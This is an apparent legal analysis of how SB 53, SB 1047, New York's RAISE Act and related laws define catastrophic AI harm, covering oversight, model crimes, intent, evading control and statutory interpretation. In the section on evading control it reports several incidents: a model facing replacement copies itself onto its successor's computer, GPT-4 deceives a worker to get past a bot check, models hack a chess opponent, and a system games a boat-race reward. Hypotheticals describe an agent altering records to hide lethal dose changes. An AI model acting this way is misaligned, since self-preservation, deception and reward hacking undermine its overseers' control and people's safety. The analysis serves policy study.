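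| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | Any that a model conducts | Murder, assault, extortion and theft | For both, no meaningful oversight, intervention or supervision |
| SB 3444 | No separate item | Those requiring intent, recklessness or negligence | No meaningful intervention |

### How much a human can do

None of these texts explains how to measure human involvement. Oversight can be "limited" even if someone checks on a model now and then. "No meaningful" oversight is a stricter standard, since a single well-informed check might take the model's conduct outside the definition. The original RAISE Act refers only to "intervention", while SB 53 also includes oversight and supervision. If an engineer watches a model closely throughout a disaster but never steps in, there may have been oversight without intervention.

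The word "meaningful" presumably excludes oversight that exists only on paper, such as an employee approving 500 actions an hour without reading them. A sensible test would be whether the person understood what the model was doing, had time to judge it and could have stopped it.

That test works well when the human might prevent a disaster, but badly when the human is causing it. Suppose a hacker sends an AI agent to attack an electricity company. If he names the target and leaves the agent to work alone, it acts without meaningful oversight, and SB 53's list covers the attack. If he checks each step and chooses which substations to hit next, a human is supervising, and the list probably doesn't cover the attack, even though the damage could be identical. A court could avoid this result by reading "human oversight" to mean oversight by someone trying to keep the model safe, but it would have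 to add that requirement to the text.

The problem is smaller before a model's release than after an attack. A developer assessing catastrophic risk has to forecast what its model could do. A model that can guide a hacker through an attack on a power grid may well be able to run one alone, in which case the developer has to address the risk of an autonomous attack anyway. After a supervised attack, investigators have to determine what happened, and the developer could argue that the harm did not come from a catastrophic risk and that it had nothing to report on that ground.

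### Crimes that a model commits

SB 1047 covered conduct that would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human committed it, provided the crime required intent, recklessness or gross negligence. It also covered soliciting or aiding such a crime. The fault requirement excluded strict-liability offences, for which a person can be guilty without fault. The original RAISE Act used nearly the same test under New York's penal law.

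SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), goes further and includes crimes of ordinary negligence. The bill would protect developers from liability for critical harms if they met certain conditions, so the longer list of crimes does not make it stricter on them.

The only crimes SB 53 lists are murder, assault, extortion and theft, including theft by false pretense (obtaining property through lies). The July draft had included all serious or violent felonies, which in California include arson and kidnapping. Suppose a model controlling warehouse robots deliberately starts fires that destroy $3 billion of goods but hurt nobody. Arson is not one of the four crimes, so the list would cover this disaster only if the model had also carried out a cyberattack or evaded control.

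Leaving out manslaughter probably matters more. Suppose a model running a chemical plant ignores repeated alarms, and the resulting explosion kills 70 people. A human operator who did that might be guilty of manslaughter through gross negligence, which was enough for the crime item in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. Under SB 53, the state would have to show the conduct amounted to murder.

Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the law's definition "arbitrary and ambiguous" and asks whether it applies to human error or design vulnerabilities. Neither is on the list. A design flaw counts only if it leads a model to do one of the listed things, so a model that cuts the power to a city by mistake would probably not be covered.

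New York and Illinois copied the names of the four crimes, but the names mean different things in each state. Assault in California is an attempt to injure someone, while New York requires an actual injury and Illinois requires only that the victim reasonably fear a battery. New York's penal law has no general crime called theft and uses "larceny", which includes taking property by extortion. These differences would rarely decide a case with more than 50 casualties, but they show how little the drafters adapted the text.

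### Whether a model can have criminal intent

Most serious crimes have a mental element. Murder in California requires malice, which is either an intent to kill or a conscious disregard for life. Theft generally requires an intent to deprive the owner of the property permanently. Since the law does not recognise mental states in software, the statutes treat the model's conduct as if a human had acted in its place. But they don't specify that human's mental state, which can determine whether the act is a murder or an accident.

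Suppose an agent manages the drug dispensers in a chain of hospitals. It changes some doses, and 60 patients die.

The June 2024 draft of SB 1047 addressed this by covering conduct that would be a serious or violent felony "if undertaken by a human with the requisite mental state", so a court would have assumed whatever intent the crime required. Under that test, the 60 deaths would count as murder even if the agent had confused milligrams with micrograms, because a person who set those doses in order to kill would be a murderer. The test is easy to apply, but it treats almost any fatal mistake as murder. Legislators later removed the phrase from SB 1047, and SB 53 does not include it.

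The words "if the conduct had been committed by a human" are in SB 53 so that a model's conduct can count as one of the four listed crimes even if the model has no mind. A developer could still argue that a model without a mind can never meet the mental element, but that reading would leave the four crimes with no effect, and courts avoid readings that make part of a statute pointless.

It seems more plausible that a court would infer intent from the agent's behaviour, as juries already do with people, without having to decide whether the model was conscious. If the agent looked up lethal doses, altered the records that would have exposed the change and tried another method after a pharmacist blocked the first, its behaviour would suggest murder, as it would in a person. If it misread a unit and corrected itself when someone pointed this out, its behaviour would suggest carelessness. The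 model's written reasoning could also be evidence, though it may not reflect what produced the behaviour.

The intent could also come from a person. Criminal law has long treated someone who acts through an innocent agent, such as a child or a deceived courier, as though he had committed the act. If a man told an AI agent to kill the patients and then left it alone, a court could combine his intent with the AI agent's conduct. But this rule doesn't help when a model arrives at a harmful plan that nobody asked for.

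The older texts partly avoided the problem by including gross negligence. The California Supreme Court explained in *People v. Watson* (1981) that gross negligence depends on whether a reasonable person would have been aware of the risk, while malice requires that the defendant actually was aware. A court can therefore ask what a reasonable person would have noticed about the doses without deciding what the model knew. SB 53 shortened the list to four crimes that all depend to some extent on what the wrongdoer knew or intended, which made the remaining question harder. The problem is less severe for cyberattacks, because SB 53 does not require the attack to be a crime.

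### Evading control

SB 53 also covers incidents in which a model evades "the control of its frontier developer or user". Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act listed this as a cause of critical harm. The original New York text, as reproduced by AGORA, mentions evasion only as a possibility that a developer's testing procedure had to address. The amended New York law keeps the original categories of weapons and autonomous crimes but adds evading control, so Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) is only partly right that it relies on "the same general categories of model conduct" as the original.

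SB 53 has no open-ended clause. The closest thing to one on its list is evading control, which applies however the model then does harm. For example, it covers a model that copies itself to computers its developer cannot reach and then causes a billion dollars of damage in a way legislators did not foresee.

The word "evading" suggests that the model acts to escape control. If thieves steal a model's weights, the developer loses control, but the model has not evaded anything. A jailbreak, in which a user words a request to get past a model's safeguards, is more debatable. The developer has lost some control over what the model does, and under the text, evading either the developer or the user is enough. Still, it is hard to describe a model as evading control when it does exactly what its user wants.

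Several incidents in the committee's analysis help to show where the boundary might be. In one experiment, a model due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for the new version, a clear attempt to evade its developer. In another test, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision when it tried to hire a worker to solve a puzzle designed to block bots. It deceived the worker and tried to get around a website's defences, but this is not obviously the same as evading its developer or user. Other models that were losing at chess cheated by trying to hack the opposing program, which would count as evasion only on a very broad view of control.

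In an older case, a system learned to play a boat-racing video game by driving in circles and catching fire, because this earned more points than winning. The system pursued the wrong goal, but it did not resist being stopped. If a frontier model did something comparable while running a port, it could cause enormous damage without having evaded control. The committee noted that these behaviours arose in research settings and that experts disagree considerably about the risk.

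### A cyberattack on hospitals

Suppose a criminal asks a frontier model how to disable a group of California hospitals. The model identifies a flaw in their software, writes the code to exploit it and explains when to run each command. The criminal follows the instructions himself and destroys records and equipment worth $2 billion. Assume that he needed the model's help and could not have found it elsewhere.

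Under SB 1047 this is a critical harm. The hospital networks are critical infrastructure because losing them would have a debilitating effect on public health in the state. The damage is four times the $500 million threshold. The model provided precise instructions, so the harm counts even though a human typed the commands.

The original RAISE Act is less clear. No CBRN weapon was involved, so the state would have to rely on the item covering crimes, which requires a model to act with no meaningful human intervention. The criminal chose the target and carried out the attack, which looks like substantial intervention. The state's best argument would be that the relevant conduct was writing the instructions, which the model did without help, and that the act covered aiding and abetting. But aiding a crime usually requires knowing the criminal's purpose and intending to help, which again raises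 the problem of a model's mental state. The act also set a stricter causal test for harm that another person inflicts.

The attack almost certainly falls outside SB 53's list of causes. It was a cyberattack, but the criminal conducted it and the model only gave him advice. SB 53 doesn't mention aiding and abetting. If he demanded a ransom, he also committed the extortion himself. The model did not evade its user's control, and a jailbreak would give the state only a weak argument that it had evaded its developer's. The result would be the same if 200 patients had died, because even a severe disaster must have a listed cause.

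SB 53 would cover the attack if the criminal had given an AI agent the name of the hospital group and left it to work alone. It would also cover an attack in which he followed the model's expert instructions for making a nerve agent and released it in the hospitals himself. The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the original scenario, because the model assisted in a cyberattack.

### The case for a closed list

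The main argument for limiting the law to a few causes of disaster draws on the work of Newsom's working group, led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. The group recommended that policymakers concentrate on "marginal risk", the danger that AI models add to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee used this recommendation to justify SB 53's list. With a short list, developers also know what to test for, and the law doesn't become a general law on software accidents. Using the same list in several states simplifies compliance, and MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared framework as the basis for a de facto national standard.

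Marginal risk is a good reason to include weapons and hacking, but a weaker one to include murder and assault, which have never required expert knowledge. However, the committee also pointed out that models can now act with little or no human prompting. The marginal-risk argument gives no reason to exclude the hospital attack, because an attack that the criminal could not have carried out without a model's instructions is a clear case of marginal risk.

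The California Chamber of Commerce gave a better reason for that exclusion in 2024, when it objected to SB 1047. In a passage the committee quoted, it argued that liability should rest with "the user who intended to do harm", because a developer cannot foresee or block every misuse. That is a reasonable concern about a law that makes developers liable for what their customers do, but it applies less to a disclosure law like SB 53, which already covers users who intend harm with CBRN weapons.

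Unlike weapons, hacking has many legitimate uses. To test their own systems, security staff ask models for the same kind of code that criminals want. A law that treated all help with cyberattacks as dangerous would cover much ordinary defensive work. But SB 53's severity threshold would exclude most of that work, and legislators could also have required the help to be expert-level, as they did for weapons.

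### What the list leaves out

Some of the best evidence that the list is too short comes from the legislature. The committee warned that malicious groups, including state-sponsored ones, could use AI to attack power grids. The act's findings, in AGORA's copy of SB 53, refer to catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions" and give AI-enabled hacking as an example. Yet the definition leaves out human-supervised hacking, as well as malfunctions in which a model neither commits a listed crime nor evades control. The committee also quoted Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, on the dangers of persuasive AI, which aren't on any of the lists.

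In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the act "lacks updateability" and that a federal law should let agencies begin formal standard-setting and hold companies to the resulting standards. The group was criticising the whole act, but its point applies strongly to the list of routes, which only the legislature can extend.

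Legislators could fairly easily close the gap for human-directed cyberattacks by extending the weapons item to "expert-level assistance" in a cyberattack. This would cover the attack on the hospitals but not routine help with code. It would be narrower than the July 2025 draft, which included assistance of any quality.

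## The open-ended clause and how a court would read it

SB 1047's list of critical harms covered weapons, cyberattacks and crimes by a model, and ended with a catch-all for "other grave harms to public safety and security" of comparable severity. No court will interpret that clause because Newsom vetoed the bill, and none of the three enacted laws contains anything like it. The clause still matters because legislators who decide that SB 53's list is too short will have to either lengthen it or add a similar catch-all.

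### How the wording changed

Senator Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. That version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), ended its list with "other threats to public safety and security that are of comparable severity" to the listed harms. The amended text of April 8 kept that wording. The shorter phrase "other comparably severe threats to public safety and security" is the Senate Judiciary Committee's paraphrase in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), its analysis for a hearing on April 2.

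In these early versions, the open-ended clause filled a gap. The items on cyberattacks and on crimes by a model applied only if the damage reached $500 million, however many people died. If a cyberattack had shut down ventilators and killed 300 patients but cost the hospitals $20 million, only the open-ended clause could have covered it, because the attack fell below the damage threshold and involved no CBRN weapon.

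The June 2024 amendments, set out in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), closed that gap by adding "mass casualties" to both items. They also changed "threats" to "harms" in the open-ended clause, which by then included the word "grave". The committee gave no separate reason for this change, but it fits the committee's wider aim of expressing everything in terms of harms, since the bill had alternated between "hazardous capabilities" and "critical harms". The new word also made more sense. The bill's duties already referred to an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, so the old wording would have had developers assessing the risk of a threat, which may itself never lead to harm.

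The clause reached the final text in that form. The definition's exclusions, such as the one for publicly accessible information, applied to it too.

New York's original RAISE Act had no open-ended clause. In the text AGORA reproduces, a critical harm must come about "through either of the following" two routes. SB 53's list is also closed. A California judge could not add to it, however severe the disaster, because section 1858 of the state's Code of Civil Procedure requires judges "not to insert what has been omitted" from a statute.

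### Why leave a list open

The main argument for the clause is that nobody can list every way a new technology might cause a disaster. The lists are some evidence of this. SB 1047 had no item for a model that evades human control, but SB 53 included one a year later. The danger was already known in 2024, when the committee's June analysis opened with a letter in which current and former AI company employees warned of losing control of autonomous systems. The open-ended clause could have covered this danger before it was listed.

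Legislation is also slow. The committee quoted a think tank, the Center for a New American Security, on "the disconnect in speeds between AI progress and the policymaking process". SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise its computing thresholds every year from 2027, but only the legislature could have added to the list of harms. The open-ended clause was therefore the only part of the list that could cover unnamed harms without a new law.

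An open-ended clause also arguably gives developers more reason to study dangers that a statute doesn't list. Suppose a developer's staff discover that their model is very good at planning train derailments. SB 53's list does not include derailments that people carry out with a model's advice, so the act gives the company little reason to study this capability further. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to consider whether saboteurs using the model could kill as many people as the listed disasters.

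### Why close it

When a statute lists every harm it covers, a developer can know when it has tested for all of them. This mattered a good deal for the safety protocols that SB 1047 would have required. According to the final text from the California Legislature, a protocol would have had to include a procedure for testing for critical harms and state its requirements "in an objective manner", with enough detail for an outsider to check compliance. A developer can write an objective test for whether its model helps people make nerve agents, but would find it much harder to write one for a harm that nobody has named.

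The February version would have made this problem worse. It let a developer avoid many of the bill's safety duties by determining that it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility of a hazardous capability, but the developer had to certify the basis for that conclusion under penalty of perjury. Because hazardous capabilities included the open-ended item, someone at the company would have had to swear to the grounds for ruling out threats the bill didn't name.

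In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, the Chamber of Progress attacked a later form of this certification, complaining that the bill "forces developers to imagine every conceivable negative outcome". An open-ended list makes that complaint considerably stronger, although the association was not objecting to the clause itself. Legislators eventually removed the certification and the threat of perjury, but they kept the clause and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of any critical harm, listed or not.

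The drafters allowed less flexibility elsewhere in the bill. In *Guide to SB 1047*, a detailed defence of the nearly final text, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described a conflict between keeping the law adaptable and calming people who feared that officials would abuse any discretion. An early draft covered models with performance similar to those trained with 10^26 operations. Critics disliked this and distrusted a proposal to let a regulator adjust the threshold. Legislators settled on a $100 million cost test that no agency could lower. Mowshowitz concluded that only simple, unchangeable rules could satisfy people with that fear. The open-ended clause attracted the same suspicion, as his reasoning would predict.

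### Could California have called misinformation a grave harm?

In an online debate over the nearly final version of SB 1047, one critic imagined Governor Newsom scrolling through X and seeing a misleading political image made by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Newsom calls it a threat to democracy and tells the attorney general to shut Grok down. The attorney general replies that the bill deals only with catastrophes. Newsom says the future of the nation is at stake and asks what could be more catastrophic.

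A defender of the bill answered that the definition was specific. It covered weapons of mass destruction, mass casualties and $500 million in damage, so an attorney general who tried to apply it to a misleading image would probably lose. The defender added that a governor who wanted to abuse his power would do better to declare an emergency, which he could already do.

The critic replied that this summary left out the open-ended clause, under which a court could easily decide that misinformation was a grave harm to public safety and security. The critic expected judges to read loose words in whatever way was politically convenient, though not to ignore the text. The critic argued that the usual checks might not work because one party has long controlled California's government. The federal courts might eventually strike the law down for interfering with interstate commerce, but until then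 developers would censor their models as a precaution.

When the two discussed a bet, the critic made the narrower prediction that the bill's Board of Frontier Models would issue "best practices" guidance discouraging misinformation or deceptive images. The defender pointed out that this was a much weaker claim, since voluntary guidance is very different from a court holding a company liable.

The defender was probably right about the courts. The bill's history mostly suggests that legislators were worried about physical and economic disasters. The committee's June analysis said the release ban would apply "only in extreme cases", where there was an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage. Outside observers understood the bill the same way. In September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment contrasted it with other state efforts, which addressed problems such as misinformation,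 abuse and discrimination. The same legislature also passed a separate law against deceptive election deepfakes, AB 2839, which suggests that legislators did not think SB 1047 already covered them.

But the critic was right that the summary had left out important words. A state lawyer could have quoted the Senate Judiciary Committee's remark that people had already used AI to "spread misinformation, and subvert democracy". The committee then described the bill as a way to avoid "the more catastrophic possibilities", which a developer's lawyer would quote in reply.

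The prediction about guidance was more realistic than the one about liability. As Mowshowitz explained, the board would have issued nonbinding guidance on preventing risks. If the bill had not been vetoed, a board that wanted to mention election deepfakes could have cited the clause as its reason, and a cautious company might have complied without asking whether a court would agree.

### How courts read a general phrase at the end of a list

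Courts approach this problem with several rules of thumb called canons of construction. One is *ejusdem generis*, Latin for "of the same kind". When a general phrase follows a list of specific things, a court reads the phrase to cover only similar things. Under a related canon, *noscitur a sociis* ("it is known by its associates"), a word takes some of its meaning from the words around it.

The Supreme Court's *Fischer v. United States* (2024) illustrates both with a zoo sign that tells visitors not to "pet, feed, yell or throw objects at the animals, or otherwise disturb them". A visitor who eats lunch in front of a hungry gorilla may well disturb it with the smell, but has not broken the rule, because every example on the sign involves harassing the animals directly.

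In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court decided whether a fish was a "tangible object" under a law passed after the Enron accounting scandal. The law makes it a crime to destroy "any record, document, or tangible object" to obstruct an investigation. Prosecutors charged John Yates under it because he had a crew member throw undersized red grouper overboard after a federal inspector found them on his boat in the Gulf of Mexico. Four justices read "tangible object" in light of "record" and "document" and limited it to objects that people use to record or preserve information, such as hard drives. A fifth justice agreed with the result on narrower grounds, so Yates won. The four dissenters would have given "tangible object" its ordinary meaning, which includes fish.

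*Fischer* concerned a neighbouring part of the same law. One subsection punishes anyone who corruptly alters, destroys or conceals records, documents or objects to keep them out of an official proceeding. The next punishes anyone who "otherwise obstructs, influences, or impedes" a proceeding. Prosecutors charged Joseph Fischer under the second subsection, accusing him of joining the invasion of the Capitol on January 6, 2021. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the second subsection covers only conduct that impairs the evidence or other things used in the proceeding.

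The majority considered two readings of the general phrase. The phrase might prohibit all obstruction, with the earlier subsection just giving examples, or it might fill gaps around the specific conduct already listed. The majority chose the second reading because the first would have made the specific words unnecessary. It also worried that the first reading would let prosecutors seek up to 20 years in prison for ordinary lobbying or protest. Eliason (2024), in *Fischer v. United States*, accused a "supposedly textualist" court of ignoring the text.

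The canons do not always narrow a phrase. In *Ali v. Federal Bureau of Prisons* (2008), a federal prisoner said that officers had lost some of his belongings when he moved between prisons. A statute barred claims over property detained by "any officer of customs or excise or any other law enforcement officer". Ali argued that the last words meant only officers who enforce customs or excise laws, but the Supreme Court rejected that reading by five votes to four.

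The majority in *Ali* declined to apply *ejusdem generis* partly because the statute had one specific category followed by one general one, not a list of several items. The majority also saw no relevant feature that customs and excise officers shared and other officers lacked, and it considered the phrase "any other" very broad. Justice Kennedy replied in dissent that the canon doesn't need a long list and that the shared feature was collecting revenue.

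SB 1047's clause is more like the law in *Fischer*. It follows three detailed items and says "other grave harms" without the emphatic "any". A developer would also have a strong argument that reading the clause to cover every harm of similar size would make the word "precise" in the cyberattack item redundant. That item covers a model's advice only if it amounts to "precise instructions", but under the broad reading, an attack that used vague advice and caused similar harm would count anyway.

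Finding what the items have in common is harder. *The Association Game* (Ziemnick, 2025) identifies this as a general problem with *noscitur a sociis*, and reports that some scholars think judges can use the canon to bring in their own policy preferences. In SB 1047, the shared feature might be death and destruction, hostile or blameworthy conduct (since the list consists of weapons, attacks and crimes), or danger that results from advanced AI in particular. Each answer gives the clause a different scope, and the text does not specify which is correct.

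A California court reading a state law would not have to follow these federal decisions, but it would probably reason in much the same way. Section 3534 of the state's Civil Code contains the maxim that "particular expressions qualify those which are general". The California Supreme Court used *ejusdem generis* in *Harris v. Capital Growth Investors XIV* (1991), where a landlord required tenants to earn at least three times the rent. The state's main civil rights law for businesses listed traits such as sex, race and religion, and earlier decisions had treated the list as illustrative. Income discrimination can hurt people as badly as some of the discrimination on the list, but the court held that courts could not extend the list to income because the listed traits were personal, not financial.

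### Does "comparable severity" concern only size?

The drafters arguably settled which feature the unlisted harms must share with the listed ones by requiring comparable *severity*. When a legislature names the required similarity, a court has less reason to look for another. On this reading, any harm to public safety and security counts if it is severe enough.

A court might still require more than comparable severity, as a case on a federal sentencing law shows. The Armed Career Criminal Act imposes at least 15 years in prison on people who illegally possess a gun after three convictions for violent felonies or serious drug offences. Its definition of a violent felony included burglary, arson, extortion, crimes involving explosives, and any crime that "otherwise involves conduct that presents a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Like SB 1047's clause, that last phrase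 seems to set a test of degree. But in *Begay v. United States* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a crime had to be similar to the listed crimes in kind as well as in level of risk. It excluded drunk driving, though dangerous, because the listed crimes typically involve purposeful, violent and aggressive conduct.

SB 1047 differs from that law in a way that helps the state. The clause compares *harms*, and most of the list separates harm from conduct. In the cyberattack item, for example, the harm is mass casualties or damage, and the attack is the conduct that causes it. If harm means only the outcome, the clause does not specify the conduct that leads to it.

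However a court reads "severity", the phrase "public safety and security" also limits the kind of harm the clause covers. Next to "public safety", "security" most naturally refers to protection from violence and physical danger. But the bill's definition of critical infrastructure refers to "physical security, economic security, public health, or safety". A developer would argue that legislators wrote "economic security" when they meant it and left it out of this clause. The state would answer that the definition treats economic security as one type of security, so the unqualified word includes it.

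The bill's findings don't settle the matter. Their warning of "novel threats to public safety and security" repeats the clause's phrase and suggests a broad purpose, but their examples are weapons of mass destruction and weapons with cyber-offensive capabilities.

A court would probably have required the harm to be similar in kind as well as size, because a test of size alone would make the other items almost useless. The clause would still have covered some important cases. For example, saboteurs might follow a model's detailed plan to derail several passenger trains and kill 400 people. They use no CBRN weapon or cyberattack and direct every step themselves, but the harm is as severe as a listed one and involves the same sort of deliberate mass killing as the weapons item.

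A smaller problem is how large the harm must be, since "comparable" does not mean "equal or greater". If a cyberattack does $450 million in damage, the state might argue that this is comparable to $500 million. A court should reject that argument, because it would turn an exact threshold into an approximate one. The argument is more plausible for harms that the list does not address, where the $500 million figure would be a guide.

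### When a law is too vague to enforce

A developer could also challenge the clause as unconstitutionally vague. The due process clauses of the federal constitution forbid the government to punish people under a law so unclear that they cannot tell what it prohibits. The rule also protects people from officials who might use a vague law to target whomever they like, which is the danger in the story about Newsom and Grok.

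The phrase "serious potential risk of physical injury" in the sentencing law from *Begay* eventually failed this test, and the Supreme Court struck it down in *Johnson v. United States* (2015). The Court's earlier decisions had required judges to imagine the ordinary version of a defendant's previous crime, rather than look at what the defendant had actually done. Judges then had to estimate how likely that version was to injure someone and decide whether the risk was serious enough, using the listed crimes as a guide. People disagreed at every step. The Court had tried to explain the phrase in four earlier cases and concluded that it could not be made to work.

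*Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018) extended this reasoning to immigration law. James Dimaya, a permanent resident, faced deportation after two burglary convictions. The government relied on a definition of "crime of violence" that included felonies involving, by their nature, a "substantial risk" that the offender would use physical force. The Court held that this definition had the same two defects, since judges had to imagine an ordinary version of the crime and the level of risk required was uncertain. Deportation is a civil matter, but the Court applied the strict test because the penalty is so severe.

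Like the law in *Johnson*, SB 1047's clause gives a short list of rather different examples and then extends to anything comparable. The main difference is that after a disaster, a court could count the actual deaths and damage instead of having to imagine an ordinary case. The Court said in *Johnson* that the many laws applying a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct are generally acceptable. The clause would be more vulnerable before a disaster, when the attorney general might try to stop a release because of a harm that was both unlisted and hypothetical. Even then, the court would be considering a particular model with actual test results.

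A court would also apply a less strict vagueness test to the clause than to a criminal law. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a shop selling pipes and other accessories challenged an Illinois village's ordinance that required a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". The shop objected that it could not tell which items the ordinance covered. The Supreme Court upheld the ordinance and explained why courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation. Such laws often deal with a narrow subject, and companies plan their conduct carefully, can be expected to read the laws that affect them, and can sometimes ask the regulator what a law means. Civil penalties also harm people less than prison does.

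Most of this applies to a company that spends over $100 million training a model. It has lawyers, and it could presumably ask officials for their view of an unfamiliar danger. But the subject of SB 1047's clause was not narrow, and the stakes could be high, because a court might have stopped a company from releasing its most valuable product. In *Dimaya*, Justice Gorsuch doubted that civil laws should get a more lenient test, since many civil penalties are now harsher than criminal ones, but his view has not become the rule.

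California's courts also distinguish between contexts. In *People v. Superior Court (Engert)* (1982), the California Supreme Court struck down a provision that made murderers eligible for the death penalty if the killing was "especially heinous, atrocious, or cruel", because it found those words too vague for that purpose. But in *Cranston v. City of Richmond* (1985), it let a city dismiss a police officer for "conduct unbecoming" an employee after he led other officers on a high-speed chase while off duty. The phrase was just as vague, but any officer would have understood that it covered such a chase. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the court upheld a civil injunction against gang members, again stressing that broad words become clearer when a court applies them to particular facts.

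"Grave", much like "heinous", would give a developer very little guidance on its own. The comparison with listed harms makes it more definite, although "mass casualties" had no number attached. A court troubled by the wording would be more likely to narrow the clause than to strike it down, because under another Civil Code maxim, in section 3541, courts prefer an interpretation that gives effect to a law over one that makes it void. The clause would therefore probably have survived, but with a role closer to the gap-filling one in *Fischer* than to a general power over AI.

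Courts are less lenient when a law threatens constitutional rights, such as free speech. *Hoffman Estates* identified such a threat as perhaps the most important factor in deciding how clear a law must be. If the state had used the clause against what a model writes about politics, the company could have demanded much greater precision.

### Three disasters the list does not name

The following cases test how far the clause might have reached.

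In the first scenario, 40 investment funds rely on the same frontier model to manage their trades. The model misreads a news report, and all 40 funds sell at once. American shares lose $2 trillion in an afternoon, but nobody is hurt.

In the second, a political group uses a model to write and send millions of personalised messages in the week before an election for governor. Many contain false claims about a candidate, and others give the wrong voting date. Researchers later conclude that the campaign probably changed the result.

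In the third, a utility lets a model manage part of its electricity grid. The model misinterprets a faulty sensor and shuts down the wrong lines, which damages several large transformers. Five million people lose power for ten days during a heatwave. Ninety die, and the losses come to $4 billion. The model is not trying to hurt anyone or escape control.

| Case | SB 1047's clause, if only size matters | SB 1047's clause, if kind matters too | SB 53 |
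|---|---|---|---|
| Market collapse | Possibly | Probably not | No |
| Election disinformation | Probably not | No | No |
| Power failure | Yes | Uncertain | No |

**The market collapse.** The state's best argument is the size of the loss, which is 4,000 times the $500 million threshold. SB 1047 also had no exclusion for falling share prices, unlike the laws in California and New York today. But a court might doubt that a fall in prices is "damage", particularly if most of it reverses within days. The larger obstacle is the phrase "public safety and security", which does not naturally describe an afternoon's fall in the stock market, even if security includes economic security. The cyberattack item also weakens the state's case. A stock exchange is probably critical infrastructure, so an *attack* that did $500 million in damage to one would have counted. Legislators thought about large economic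 losses and tied them to attacks and crimes.

The result might change if the model had deliberately manipulated prices. The crime item would not clearly apply, because it covered only crimes in the Penal Code, and California's ban on market manipulation is in its Corporations Code. The state could argue that the open-ended clause fills accidental gaps like this one. A developer would respond that the drafters deliberately chose one code out of many. The state would have a better case here than in the original example, but it would still have to explain how public safety was involved.

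**The election disinformation campaign** fails even on size, because the listed harms involve casualties or damage, and a stolen election for governor may involve neither. Many people would call it worse than a $500 million cyberattack, but the clause gives a court no way to make that judgement about the value of democracy. If a judge tried, the company would object on both vagueness and free speech grounds. It might succeed, judging by what happened to AB 2839, California's law against election deepfakes. Newsom signed it in September 2024, and about two weeks later a federal judge blocked most of it on free speech grounds, although it was far more specific than the clause.

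False information can still cause the kind of harm the clause requires. Suppose the group had instead sent fake evacuation orders during a wildfire and directed thousands of drivers onto a burning road, where 200 died. The clause would probably have covered this because of the mass casualties, an obvious harm to public safety, and not because the orders were false. The critic's story about Grok involves no comparable harm.

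**The power failure** looks very much like a listed harm. If a hacker had used the model to cause the same failure, with the same deaths and losses, the cyberattack item would have applied. The open-ended clause easily covers the failure if size is the only test, and most people would call ten days without electricity in a heatwave a grave harm to public safety.

SB 1047's crime item required at least gross negligence, but the model only made a mistake. If the mistake was bad enough, the item might apply. If it was one that a competent engineer might make, the developer would argue that the drafters chose to leave out ordinary mistakes, so the open-ended clause cannot cover them. Otherwise the gross negligence requirement would have no effect, because the crime item and the clause required the same scale of harm.

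A court following *Fischer* might well accept that argument. A court more inclined to follow *Ali* would note that the clause concerns the severity of harms and never mentions fault. It could add that the crime item deals with crimes, and that the drafters left serious accidents, a separate subject, to the clause. Neither reading is unreasonable. This ambiguity is a rather serious weakness, because one of the first things a developer would want to know is whether the law covers a large accident in critical infrastructure.

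Legislators who want to cover accidents could list them explicitly, for example by including failures of critical infrastructure that a model causes while operating it. The same severity threshold could apply. Developers would then know to test for such failures, and a court would not have to decide whether an accident caused by a misread sensor is similar enough to weapons, hacking and crime to be covered.

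## Broader definitions in the EU AI Act and older disaster laws

SB 53 and the laws modelled on it cover only a short list of causes. The EU AI Act uses much more general language, and older laws on nuclear accidents, terrorism and civil emergencies combine lists, numbers and general phrases in different ways. Two of the older laws are especially useful because American officials had to decide whether a real disaster met the definition. Neither the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 nor the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013 received the legal label.

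### Systemic risk and serious incidents in the EU

The EU AI Act of 2024 has two terms for grave harm from advanced AI. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risk", and they must report any "serious incident".

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the many companies that build products on a model.

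This definition has no casualty figure and no list of weapons or crimes. A model that could swing a national election could easily pose a systemic risk through its effect on society, although SB 53 does not cover that danger.

The definition still covers only risks "specific" to high-impact capabilities, which are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A developer could therefore argue that a risk falls outside the definition if older models pose it too. This reasoning resembles the idea of marginal risk that California legislators used to justify their list. As the best models improve, an ability that once counted as high-impact may also stop counting, even though it is as dangerous as before.

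The wording about the market is also odd because, read literally, it excludes harm to public health that has no significant impact on the EU market. Regulators are unlikely to insist on this reading, but a developer's lawyers could argue for it.

A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health
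- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

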